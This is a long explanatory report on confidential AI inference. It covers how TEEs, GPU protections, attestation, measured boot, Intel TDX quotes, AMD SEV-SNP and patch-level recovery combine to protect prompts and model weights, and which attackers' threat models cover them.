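# How trust is combined across hardware components in confidential AI inference

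## What is a confidential inference node made of, and what does it promise?

Confidential AI inference means running an AI model on a server so that the server's operator cannot read users' questions, the model's answers or, in some arrangements, the model itself. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce output from input. Confidential inference is a form of confidential computing, which aims to protect data while a computer is working on it. Encryption has long protected data in storage and data crossing a network, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with it.

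At each layer of a language model, the server multiplies a list of numbers derived from the prompt by a table of numbers learned in training, called weights. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Ordinary encryption makes numbers look random, and multiplying them in that form doesn't give a usable result. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but it is still too immature for inference at the scale and speed required, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

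The prompt, the weights and the answer have to exist in readable form somewhere inside the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the data exposed in memory and on the links between chips when a server has no special protection: the prompt, the generated tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the weights, and the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, could copy all of it.

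Companies already sell protection against this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) names several smaller providers with confidential inference in production. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The product is in alpha and has no general release date, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*.

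### Three parties and their secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three roles. The model owner trained the model, or adapted an existing one with its own data. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers. The service provider, often a cloud company, runs the computers.

The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculation) from the data owner and the service provider. The data owner wants to hide prompts and answers from the other two. The service provider has no secret of its own here, but it wants to host the service and be able to show both customers that it cannot access their material.

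One organisation can fill two roles. A hospital that runs a purchased model in its own server room is both data owner and service provider, so the weights, rather than the data, need protecting from the hospital. When an AI developer serves its own model from its own machines, only the users' data needs to be hidden from the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat confidential data and confidential weights as separate goals, and a system may meet either or both. The reasons for protecting weights can go beyond commercial ones, and the two companies cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models whose theft would be dangerous.

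The program that loads and runs the model is normally not secret. It has to handle both the weights and the prompts in readable form, so each party has reason to inspect it for leaks.

### The basic terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the operating system and the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Most mobile phones contain one, which protects data such as the face template that unlocks the phone. Servers usually use confidential virtual machines, in which the whole virtual machine, including its own operating system, runs as a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

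Unlike an ordinary program, a TEE is isolated by hardware. On a conventional computer, the operating system can inspect every program it runs, and the hypervisor can inspect every operating system above it. Hardware isolation prevents both. For example, the hardware disables breakpoints and traces inside a TEE, so an administrator can't use them to debug it.

Memory encryption extends the protection beyond the processor chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. If someone copies a page of that memory from outside, the copy is ciphertext.

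Neither protection helps a user who has sent a prompt to the wrong program. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a private connection to a well-sealed environment, where the software forwards every prompt to an insurance company. Users therefore need to know what is running inside. A measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, identifies it with a short fingerprint. If somebody adds one line to the inference program to write prompts to a log file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

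Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, that identifies the hardware and includes such measurements of what it is running. A hospital's software could check the signature, compare the measurement with that of the version the hospital's auditors had read, and send a patient's record only if both checks passed. The service or program that checks the attestation is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party.

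A signature is only as trustworthy as the key that made it. Another key can certify that one, and so on, but the chain has to end at a root of trust, a component that is trusted without being checked. In NVIDIA's current Blackwell GPUs, the root of trust is a private signing key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon and, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, never exposes to software, firmware or the host. The host is the hypervisor, operating system and other software on the machine that lie outside the TEE.

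The last term is the trusted computing base, which is everything that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means depended on, not proven trustworthy. For the confidentiality of prompts, the base includes the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine, because a serious enough bug there exposes the prompt however secure the hardware is. It excludes a network card that only ever carries encrypted prompts.

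### The parts of one node

A node is one server that performs inference. Asad and Grunseid's test machine had two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs; Gu and colleagues used two AMD processors and eight older NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

| Part | Job | Usual maker |
|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Run the confidential virtual machine, which takes in requests, turns text into tokens and gives the GPU its work | Intel or AMD |
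| Security core or enclave of the processor | Guards keys and produces signed attestations | Intel or AMD |
| DRAM | Holds the working data of the processor | A memory company |
| GPU | Does nearly all of the model's arithmetic | NVIDIA |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Holds the weights, the key-value cache and intermediate results beside the GPU | A memory company, in NVIDIA's package |
| PCIe link | Connects the processor with the GPUs | Board and chip makers |
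| NVLink and its switches | Connect GPUs with each other when one is too small for the model | NVIDIA |
| Network card and disks | Bring in prompts and stored weights, and send answers out | Various |
| Management controller | Lets the operator configure and maintain the server remotely | Board maker or its supplier |
| TPM (trusted platform module) | Keeps a record of measurements taken during start-up and signs it | A chip company, or firmware |
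| Firmware | Starts and controls almost every part above | The maker of each part |

Several of these rows cover more than one component. An H100 contains a number of small processors and engines that perform security tasks, and NVIDIA has published so little about them that Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct their roles from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic. One checks the signatures on the GPU's firmware. Another establishes encryption keys with the driver in the confidential virtual machine. A third appears to produce the attestation report, and separate copy engines encrypt and decrypt data in transit. In some systems, the GPU's own boot code and a controller from another company, Microchip, both check the GPU's first firmware.

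The management controller is a small, separate computer that operators reach over its own channel, without going through the main operating system. It is easy to overlook because no prompt needs to pass through it, but Gu and colleagues count it among the routes an attacker could use to interact with a GPU's configuration.

Firmware matters because it runs before the software that a user might want to inspect. Secure boot blocks code that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot lets the code run but records its hash in the TPM, so that a verifier can reject it later. A machine may use both mechanisms.

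### One prompt, from arrival to answer

Before the first prompt arrives, the node has to obtain the model weights, which are stored encrypted. It gets the key to decrypt them through a process called key release. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the TEE obtains a short-lived public and private key pair, puts the public key into its attestation document, and sends the document to a key server. The key server checks the document, encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only the holder of the private key can open it, and sends it back. The host carries these messages but can't read anything useful in them, because the private key never leaves the TEE.

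A user's software can protect the prompt in much the same way. It checks the attestation document, then encrypts the prompt with the public key in that document so that only the TEE can read it. Some services instead decrypt the prompt when it reaches the provider, before passing it to the TEE. The provider can then read the prompt, and the confidential node protects only the weights.

If the encryption runs all the way to the TEE, the network card receives ciphertext. The card cannot access the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so it places the ciphertext in a shared buffer outside that memory. The virtual machine copies the ciphertext in and decrypts it, making the prompt readable for the first time since it left the user. Isolation protects the prompt inside the processor chip, and the memory controller encrypts any part of it that goes out to DRAM.

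The virtual machine turns the text into tokens and must send them to a GPU. On Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, the GPU cannot access the private memory either. The driver therefore encrypts the data again, with a key that the virtual machine and the GPU share, and puts it in another shared area, known as a bounce buffer or staging buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data across the PCIe link, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. The contents are protected in transit, but some of the surrounding traffic is visible. Gu and colleagues found that commands to one of the GPU's processors had encrypted payloads but mostly unencrypted metadata.

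GPU memory is the second place where the prompt is readable. The sources agree that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted, but they disagree about Blackwell. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, says both Hopper and Blackwell control access to GPU memory but leave the stored bits unencrypted, since every step of the calculation needs them at full speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but it reports no test of the feature and appeared when no cloud provider offered that chip in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their study measures speed and takes the security guarantee as given. For Blackwell, the cautious assumption is that the bits are unencrypted and are protected by access control and the difficulty of probing memory sealed in the same package as the GPU.

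If the model is too large for one GPU, intermediate results computed from the prompt also travel between GPUs. On the B200 machine that Asad and Grunseid measured, NVLink traffic is encrypted. NVIDIA dropped this encryption on eight-GPU Hopper servers to gain speed, so the data is also readable on those links.

The answer goes back the way the prompt came. The GPU encrypts each new token for the virtual machine, which decrypts it, turns it into text, encrypts the text for the user and passes it to the network card. Because the model produces tokens one at a time, a long answer requires hundreds of transfers from the GPU to the processor.

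All this encryption slows inference only slightly when the software is configured well, so performance is no longer much of a reason to go without protection. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on their B200 machine. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with standard configurations. In NVIDIA's own tests of one large model on a newer Blackwell server, the loss was between 1.0 and 7.5%.

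A service may also split the work across machines. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, an account of early research, one server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again before a second server runs the model. Users of such a system need the promise to hold for both servers.

### The promise

The node promises confidentiality and integrity, meaning that the host can't read the protected data, and can't alter the data or the program without detection. It also provides an attestation that a stranger can check before sending anything. It doesn't promise availability, because whoever controls the host can switch the machine off at any time. Gu and colleagues exclude such denial of service from the guarantee. A valid attestation can show that a particular program ran, but not that the model's answers, about medicine for example, are true.

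The evidence also has to reach the right person. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as optional for the data owner to be able to verify the program and trace where the data goes inside it. A data owner who can't do this may still get confidential treatment, but has to take the model owner's word for it.

The prompt in the example passed through products of several companies, and each company can vouch only for its own. A valid signature from an NVIDIA GPU is good evidence that the GPU is genuine, but not that the virtual machine feeding it keeps prompts confidential. That virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who compromises it has in effect defeated the GPU's protection as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) give the manufacturer's view in *NVIDIA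 Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Each layer of a system relies on the layer beneath it, so they advise developers to start checking at the hardware and to judge the whole system, never one device or its firmware alone.

A promise about the node is therefore one claim about all these parts together, but the proofs come separately, from makers who are not responsible for each other's products. The central question of confidential inference is whether these proofs can together support the claim, and how much of it still holds when one of them fails.

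## Which attackers does the promise cover?

Whether a node keeps its promise depends on who attacks it and with what. Security engineers write a threat model to state which attackers a design should withstand and which it does not cover. For confidential computing, the usual reference is *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that defines and promotes the technology.

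The Consortium aims to limit what a machine's owner or operator can reach inside a TEE, to the point where trying is "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". It accepts that absolute security doesn't exist, and it warns that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. Whether a design is adequate therefore depends partly on the value of the secret it protects. An attack that costs a million dollars would hardly be worthwhile for one patient's record, but it might be for the weights of a leading AI model.

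### Attackers who work through software

The weakest attacker is another tenant, who rents a different virtual machine on the same server and tries to reach a neighbour's data. An intruder who has taken over the host is stronger. A malicious operator has the same control without breaking in, and can also choose which machine runs the service, change its configuration and, if the decryption keys are stored in the operator's own cloud, edit the rules for releasing them.

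The Consortium, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all design defenses against these three. The Consortium includes attacks from the operating system, the hypervisor, firmware and other customers' programs. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared the vendors' written threat models and found that both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV cover theft of a virtual machine's memory and processor state. NVIDIA's GPU mode addresses the same attackers with help from the processor. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell depend on a processor TEE.

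Protection against the operator also depends on somebody checking the attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes companies that move their work to confidential virtual machines without checking the attestation. They gain a barrier against administrators, but the operator could downgrade the machine or leave it unpatched, and the machine would still receive the data. The Consortium doesn't count this arrangement as confidential computing.

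### Denial of service and side channels

The promise doesn't cover availability because the host can switch the machine off. A cloud company also needs control over processor time, memory and network connections to share one server among many customers. Bertani et al. found that Intel and AMD both exclude denial of service against the virtual machine, but both cover the reverse case, in which a virtual machine tries to disable the hypervisor. An outage does limited harm to users because it reveals no prompt, and they can notice it and send the question elsewhere.

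Side channels are a more serious gap. A side channel leaks information through the way a computer behaves, such as its timing, its power use or its traffic in a shared cache. In the Consortium's example from cryptography, a routine processes a secret number one bit at a time, doing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. An attacker who measures the processor's power use can distinguish the 0s from the 1s and read the whole number. An attacker who can measure only the total time learns the proportion of 1s, which makes the number much easier to guess. The programmer can remove both signals by adding a dummy addition for every 0.

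The fix in this example is made in the program, not the chip, so the Consortium divides responsibility for side channels among TEE makers, other suppliers and application developers. It also calls the absence of exploitable side channels a key assumption behind a TEE's confidentiality. According to Bertani et al., the threat models of TDX and SEV both exclude architectural side channels.

Researchers have already exploited this gap in AI inference. A commentator's article, *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a TDX virtual machine, even though the memory encryption worked as intended. The researchers watched which parts of the cache the program touched as it turned text into tokens.

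### Attackers who can touch the machine

A technician or an intruder may have a few minutes alone with a server. The Consortium's 2022 analysis includes what it calls basic physical attacks among those the promise covers: chilling and removing memory chips to read the data they still hold, monitoring the wires between chips, and plugging a hostile device into a port.

The vendors do not promise protection against every physical attack. Bertani et al. found that Intel's threat model covers the attack on chilled memory and AMD's does not. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain on TEEs, both Intel and AMD exclude interposers on the memory bus. These devices are placed between the processor and its memory to observe or alter the signals. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat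 models for AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, exclude physical attacks.

A buyer who reads only the Consortium's analysis could conclude that confidential computing protects against bus monitoring and wrongly assume that the product does too. The Consortium did warn that vendors would set some of the limits of protection differently. It is more guarded in its 2026 paper, whose lead editor works at NVIDIA. There it says that confidential computing doesn't protect against all physical attacks and relies on the physical security of the data centre.

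That reliance became more important in 2025, when researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations by using about $1,000 of equipment on the memory bus. Guards, biometric locks and cameras now protect the keys from such equipment. The Ritual engineer thinks it is reasonable to depend on these measures for most purposes, since fitting a device to a live server in a large cloud company's building involves several people and is hard to hide.

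Someone who owns the machine has no guards to pass and no time limit. Makers of embedded devices have long faced this attacker, who often has the device in hand. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from a US research organisation, treats this as a critical difference between embedded devices and confidential computing. The Consortium covers an owner who behaves like an ordinary operator, but not one who takes the processor to a laboratory. Its definition of a TEE includes the infrastructure owner, and anyone else with physical access, among the people the TEE may have to keep out, but it excludes long or invasive work on the hardware, such as scraping away layers of a chip or probing it with an electron microscope.

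Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) note in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that the threat model of confidential virtual machines omits physical protection, so current deployments rely on trusted cloud providers. Yet an attestation doesn't identify the operator. Although the technology is meant to remove the need to trust the operator's staff, users still have to trust the physical security of the operator's building.

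### Attackers behind the manufacturer

A supply-chain attacker has access to the hardware before it reaches the customer. The Consortium treats crude changes to TEE components, such as an added debugging port, as in scope. It excludes tampering with a processor during manufacture, or with its keys when the manufacturer generates or installs them.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can hardly avoid trusting their own chips, because each company is the root of its own chain of signatures. The primary assumption in the security company enclaive's *Threat model* for TDX is that the Intel processor and the TDX module, Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines, are trustworthy. An untrustworthy processor can sign a false statement with a genuine key, and a verifier can't detect this.

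The Consortium's list doesn't include legal compulsion, so whether the promise covers it has to be inferred from the other cases. A cloud company acting under a court order is technically equivalent to a malicious operator. The TEE should resist the company's software attacks, but isn't expected to resist physical attacks that the vendors exclude. A chip maker acting under a court order is equivalent to a dishonest root of trust, which no vendor's threat model covers.

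*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* combines the two. It argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for the processors they ship, and that a government could defeat the TEE by demanding both those keys from the maker and interception from the cloud company, though neither would be enough alone. The essay acknowledges that the part about the keys is speculative. It also reports that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and bar the recipient from disclosing the demand. That figure shows that secret demands are routine, but not that any company has had to hand over a processor's keys or tap a running TEE.

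Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before joining Apple in 2025, thinks the technology is mainly valuable for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", in a remark quoted in the essay. This applies the Consortium's economic aim to governments. Glaze also thinks it is a mistake to treat confidential computing as a way to stop trusting the host altogether, because no layer of security has ever been unbreakable.

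In the table, "hostile" marks a part that the attacker may control. The promise holds against that attacker only if the parts marked "honest" really are.

| Attacker | Host software | Memory and links | Processor and GPU | Makers' keys | Consortium's 2022 scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Need not be honest | Honest | Honest | Honest | In |
| Intruder in the host | Hostile | Honest | Honest | Honest | In |
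| Operator using software | Hostile | Honest | Honest | Honest | In |
| Person with brief physical access | Hostile | Hostile | Honest | Honest | In, for basic attacks |
| Owner with a laboratory | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | Honest | Out, for invasive attacks |
| Supply-chain attacker | Need not be honest | May be hostile | May be hostile | May be hostile | In for crude changes, out for the processor and its keys |
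| Cloud company under legal order | Hostile | May be hostile | Honest | Honest | Not listed |
| Chip maker under legal order | Need not be honest | Honest | May be hostile | Hostile | Not listed |

The program inside the TEE has no column because it must be honest in every row.

### Flaws in the parts and flaws in the assembly

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker may control every machine and network resource outside the TEE, and that the model owner, the data owner and the service provider each treat the other two as attackers. They then group the risks by where the flaw originates.

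Systemic risks come with the components an inference service is built from. A processor may leak data through its cache. A GPU may let the host switch debugging back on, or load an extra program that can read confidential memory. An attacker may steal the key that signs attestations, or plant a flaw at a supplier. The people who build the service can't repair such flaws, but they can watch for disclosures and install patches quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some of these risks may fall outside the threat model.

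Introduced risks come from how the builders combine the components. For example, a model owner might keep encrypted weights in cloud storage and the decryption key in the same cloud's key service. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can then edit one access rule and decrypt the weights. The builders might also retire an enclave program because it has a security hole, but forget to revoke its permission to fetch keys. An attacker can then start the old version and exploit the hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The enclave program may also fail to switch on the GPU's protections.

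In all these cases the chips work as their makers promised, so no vendor's threat model covers the loss. Introduced risks also undermine the ranking of attackers from weak to strong, because an ordinary criminal with a stolen administrator password can obtain weights that would otherwise require an attack on the silicon. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing isn't sufficient on its own to secure an entire system, and asks providers to make the whole trusted computing base open to remote attestation.

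The boundary between the two kinds of risk is blurry. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a key server with faulty attestation signature checks as a systemic risk, although the builders may have written that server. The distinction is still useful for a node with parts from many makers, because it shows that whoever joined the parts is responsible for the connections between them.

### What RAND asks of hardware that holds model weights

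Protecting model weights places the strongest demands on TEEs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Security Level 4 (SL4) should probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

At SL4, RAND wants confidential computing as soon as it is available, on three conditions:

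- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU implementations did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and never leave it. This rules out key release from an outside server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key server itself would have to run inside the TEE.
- The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have examined in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

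Even then, RAND doesn't rely on the TEE alone. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold if all the others fail, and SL5 requires eight.

To protect models in public use at SL5, RAND proposes a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that uses secret keys without releasing them. The device would hold both the weights and their key in a tamperproof enclosure, and its hardware would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 unattainable at the time. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

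RAND's June 2024 revision did not change the levels, and a later RAND report extends the scheme from weights to algorithmic insights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has done the most to develop SL5. In the group's preliminary draft of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

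The draft is more specific than RAND about the chips. It requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the GPU's computing cores and memory, not just around the root of trust. The GPU must be able to block the host's access without help from a processor TEE, and must encrypt its links to other GPUs. The draft's goals also include availability. It applies to networks with no outside connection, which an AI company would use for training and internal work, so it doesn't cover publicly accessible services.

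Some sellers claim far more than the chip makers do. An online RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a statement by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That conflicts with the limits that Intel and AMD set on their own products, and with what RAND found about GPUs in 2024. The chip makers' narrower claims are more reliable. A model owner can't get SL4 by renting confidential GPUs, because the commercial threat models exclude the first of RAND's three conditions.

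## How does a processor prove what it is running?

An attestation has to reach the user through the host, which may be hostile. If the processor sent only the name of the program it is running, the host could change it. The processor therefore has to record what it loads somewhere that later software can't rewrite, and sign the record with a key that the host can't use.

### Measured boot

A computer starts up in layers, each of which loads the next. The first layer is code built into the chip, which nobody can change after manufacture. Before this code starts the next layer, usually firmware, it hashes that layer and stores the hash in a protected register. The firmware then does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel for the programs above it. A malicious kernel can't stop the firmware from recording its hash, because the firmware does so before the kernel runs.

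The record would be useless if the malicious kernel could overwrite it, so these registers have no ordinary write operation. Software can only extend them:

`new value = hash(old value, measurement)`

The processor appends the measurement to the old value and hashes the result. One register can summarise any number of layers this way. Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists four such registers in a TDX virtual machine, each holding a SHA-384 hash.

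Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so suppose the hash function multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 000. In the right-hand half of the table, somebody has altered the kernel slightly, changing its measurement from 305 to 306.

| Layer | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered kernel | Register afterwards |
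|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 305 | 189 | 306 | 190 |
| Inference program | 958 | 281 | 958 | 288 |

The inference program is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 288 instead of 281, so a verifier that checks for 281 will reject the machine. The register's value also depends on the order of the steps. If the kernel came before the firmware, the register would hold 547 after two steps instead of 189.

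With the toy function, an attacker whose register holds 190 can calculate that a measurement of 951 would return it to 281. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-384.

The final value alone doesn't show which layer changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier runs them through the formula and compares the result with the signed register. The log needs no protection of its own, because if the host edits an entry, the calculation no longer gives the signed value.

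Manifold Labs rents computing power from anonymous machine owners and relies on measured boot to keep them out of the virtual machines it runs on their hardware. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company prepares a virtual machine for each owner, encrypts its disk and calculates in advance what the registers should contain. A key server stores these expected values with the disk key. When the virtual machine starts, a small program sends the actual values to the server in a signed attestation. If the owner has modified the firmware or the kernel, the values differ and the server withholds the key, so the disk stays encrypted.

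### What TDX measures

TDX has a shorter chain than an ordinary server because it leaves out most of the host. An Intel-signed loader loads the TDX module and, according to Intel's white paper, records the module's measurement and security version in hardware registers. According to the same paper, a virtual machine must trust only the processor, Intel's signed code modules, the TDX module and an enclave that signs quotes.

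The TDX module measures the initial contents of the virtual machine into a register called MRTD, which software can read but not change. The four extendable registers hold later measurements. By convention, the virtual machine's firmware fills the first two, and the operating system and the programs it runs fill the others.

MRTD covers different software on different clouds. On Microsoft's Azure, it measures a layer of Microsoft software called a paravisor, not the customer's operating system, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Measurements of the customer's system are stored in a software TPM that the paravisor manages. Google's cloud gives customers a more direct view of the hardware's evidence. Google publishes its firmware and signs the expected measurements, so a customer can confirm that the firmware is the one Google meant to run.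 But Google doesn't publish the source code, so the customer would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

### How a TDX quote gets its signatures

A quote is the signed attestation document that a processor TEE produces. Intel's specification of its quote libraries (2023) describes how a quote is produced. The process relies on two small enclaves built with SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The first three steps prepare the keys, and the last two happen each time a program asks for a quote.

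1. The quoting enclave creates a pair of attestation keys and keeps the private one to itself. It writes a report about its own identity, adds a hash of the public key, and has the processor seal the report with a code that only one other enclave on the same machine can check.
2. That other enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, checks the seal. It then derives the provisioning certification key, which is unique to the processor or server and which no other enclave can derive, and signs the quoting enclave's report with it.
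3. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key. The certificate leads up to Intel's own root certificate.
4. A program in the confidential virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and supplies a short piece of data to include. The module collects the virtual machine's measurements, and a processor instruction adds the measurement of the module itself. The hardware seals the result.
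5. The quoting enclave checks this seal and signs the report with its private attestation key. The signed report is the quote.

The seals in steps 1 and 4 depend on secret keys inside the processor, so a remote user can't check them. The quoting enclave turns proof that works only within one machine into a signature anyone can check.

| Seal or signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
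| Processor's seal on the report | The TDX hardware on this machine produced the report | Whether the measured software is safe |
| Attestation key's signature on the quote | The holder of that key signed these exact measurements | Whether the holder is a genuine quoting enclave |
| Provisioning certification key's signature on the quoting enclave's report | A particular enclave on a certified Intel machine created the attestation key | Whether anyone has stolen the provisioning key |
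| Intel's signature on the certificate | Intel recognises the machine and its patch level | Where the machine is and who holds it |

Intel supplies a software library that checks all the signatures, the revocation lists, the identity of the quoting enclave and the machine's patch level. The library doesn't check the virtual machine's own measurements, because Intel can't know which program a customer expects. The service that forwards medical questions to an insurance company could get a quote that passes all these checks. The verifier has to compare the measurements with the right values itself and check the debug flags, because a virtual machine with debugging enabled should never receive real secrets.

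The verifier must also check the data that the program supplied in step 4. A hostile host could present an old quote again, so the verifier can send a random number and require the quote to contain it. The program's data can also include the public key that users need to encrypt their prompts.

Intel is working on a simpler route, in which the TDX module produces the quote itself. Intel last updated the specification in February 2026 and still describes it as open to change. In June, Xu and Fang (2026) proposed a patch to Linux's TDX code to support this route. A verifier will then need to know which route produced a quote, because each requires it to trust different software.

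### AMD's security processor and Amazon's cloud

AMD uses a separate security processor, a small core with its own firmware in the same package as the main processor. This core hashes the initial contents of a SEV-SNP virtual machine as it loads them, and later signs the attestation report itself, so AMD needs no quoting enclave. It derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of the chip's firmware. AMD certifies that key through an intermediate certificate and a root certificate.

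A SEV-SNP report contains one launch measurement and no registers that later layers can extend. To cover a kernel that loads after launch, the builder either puts the kernel's hash into the virtual machine's initial contents or adds a software TPM inside the virtual machine. A verifier has fewer signatures to check than on Intel, but the security processor's firmware does what Intel's enclaves do. Anyone who takes control of that firmware could make it sign a false report.

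Amazon's cloud, AWS, has a system called Nitro that isolates enclaves using AWS's own virtualisation system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* doesn't count Nitro as a hardware TEE, because it lacks memory encryption and the kind of hardware isolation that Intel and AMD provide. Nitro's attestation is a single signed document with one certificate chain, which ends at AWS.

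This makes a Nitro attestation easier to check than any of the others. Because only AWS can issue one, it shows who runs the machine as well as what the machine is running, whereas an Intel quote doesn't identify the operator. However, AWS is vouching for its own machines, so a user who distrusts AWS gains little from its signature. Nitro also gives no protection against an AWS employee with physical access to the server.

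### Version numbers and recovery after a flaw

A genuine processor with a known security flaw can still produce a valid signature. Attestations therefore include security version numbers, which increase when the manufacturer fixes a security flaw but not with every release. Intel also makes the provisioning certification key depend on the machine's patch level. A machine's quotes can carry a signature from the key for a given level only if the machine is at that level or above, so an operator can't pass off an unpatched server as a patched one by attaching a newer certificate.

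When Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted computing base (TCB), it starts what it calls a TCB recovery, in which it releases the fix, defines a new minimum level, and publishes new reference data for verifiers. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five TCB recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. The latest covers flaws in the TDX module. According to Intel (2026), one of these flaws may let hypervisor-level software gain extra privileges. Operators can install this fix while virtual machines keep running, if their hypervisor supports it. Fixes to other firmware may need a restart.

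Verifiers then rate each machine against the reference data. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide to the Intel Trust Authority verification service, gives "UpToDate" as the best rating and "OutOfDate" as the rating for an unpatched machine. Machines rated in between have every patch but still need a change to their settings or to the software inside the TEE.

A server can have the status "UpToDate" without the latest fixes. Intel's certification service issues new reference data on the day of disclosure, but only to verifiers that request the early version. By default, it serves older data for another 12 months. A server without the February 2026 fixes can therefore still count as up to date until 10 February 2027 with any verifier that uses the default. Intel Trust Authority applies new data at once, so two verifiers can return different results for the same server on the same day.

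The delay exists because, Intel warns, a large share of a service's users could lose access if every unpatched machine failed verification on the day of disclosure. A verifier can instead set its own limit. Intel's guide gives a sample policy that accepts an outdated machine for seven months from the date of its patch level. A verifier can also check whether a machine has the fix for a particular flaw, which makes more sense for a hospital or a model owner that knows which flaws would expose its secrets.

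The reference data can be wrong. In 2025, Intel admitted that its data for one recovery had made a BIOS update mandatory for some machines when a simpler update should have been enough. This error was on the safe side, because it made good machines fail the check. Intel (2026) disclosed a more dangerous error in August. The quote-checking library in versions 1.20 to 1.24 of its attestation software had a flaw that could undermine the integrity of measurements. Intel rated its severity 8.9 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.25. The faulty code was on the verifier's side, so an operator who had patched every server could still have lost the guarantee.

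A patch can repair faulty software, but it can't make a stolen key secret again, so Intel publishes revocation lists of provisioning certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. These lists work only if Intel learns of the theft, which the thief has good reason to hide. They also take time to reach verifiers. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* tells operators to store verification data locally and sets it to expire after 30 days, so a verifier could keep accepting a revoked certificate for about a month.

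The owner of an affected machine can reset its keys and register it with Intel again under a new identity. But no update can replace the processor's circuits or the keys fused into them, so if the flaw is in the hardware, the new keys are as exposed as the old ones.

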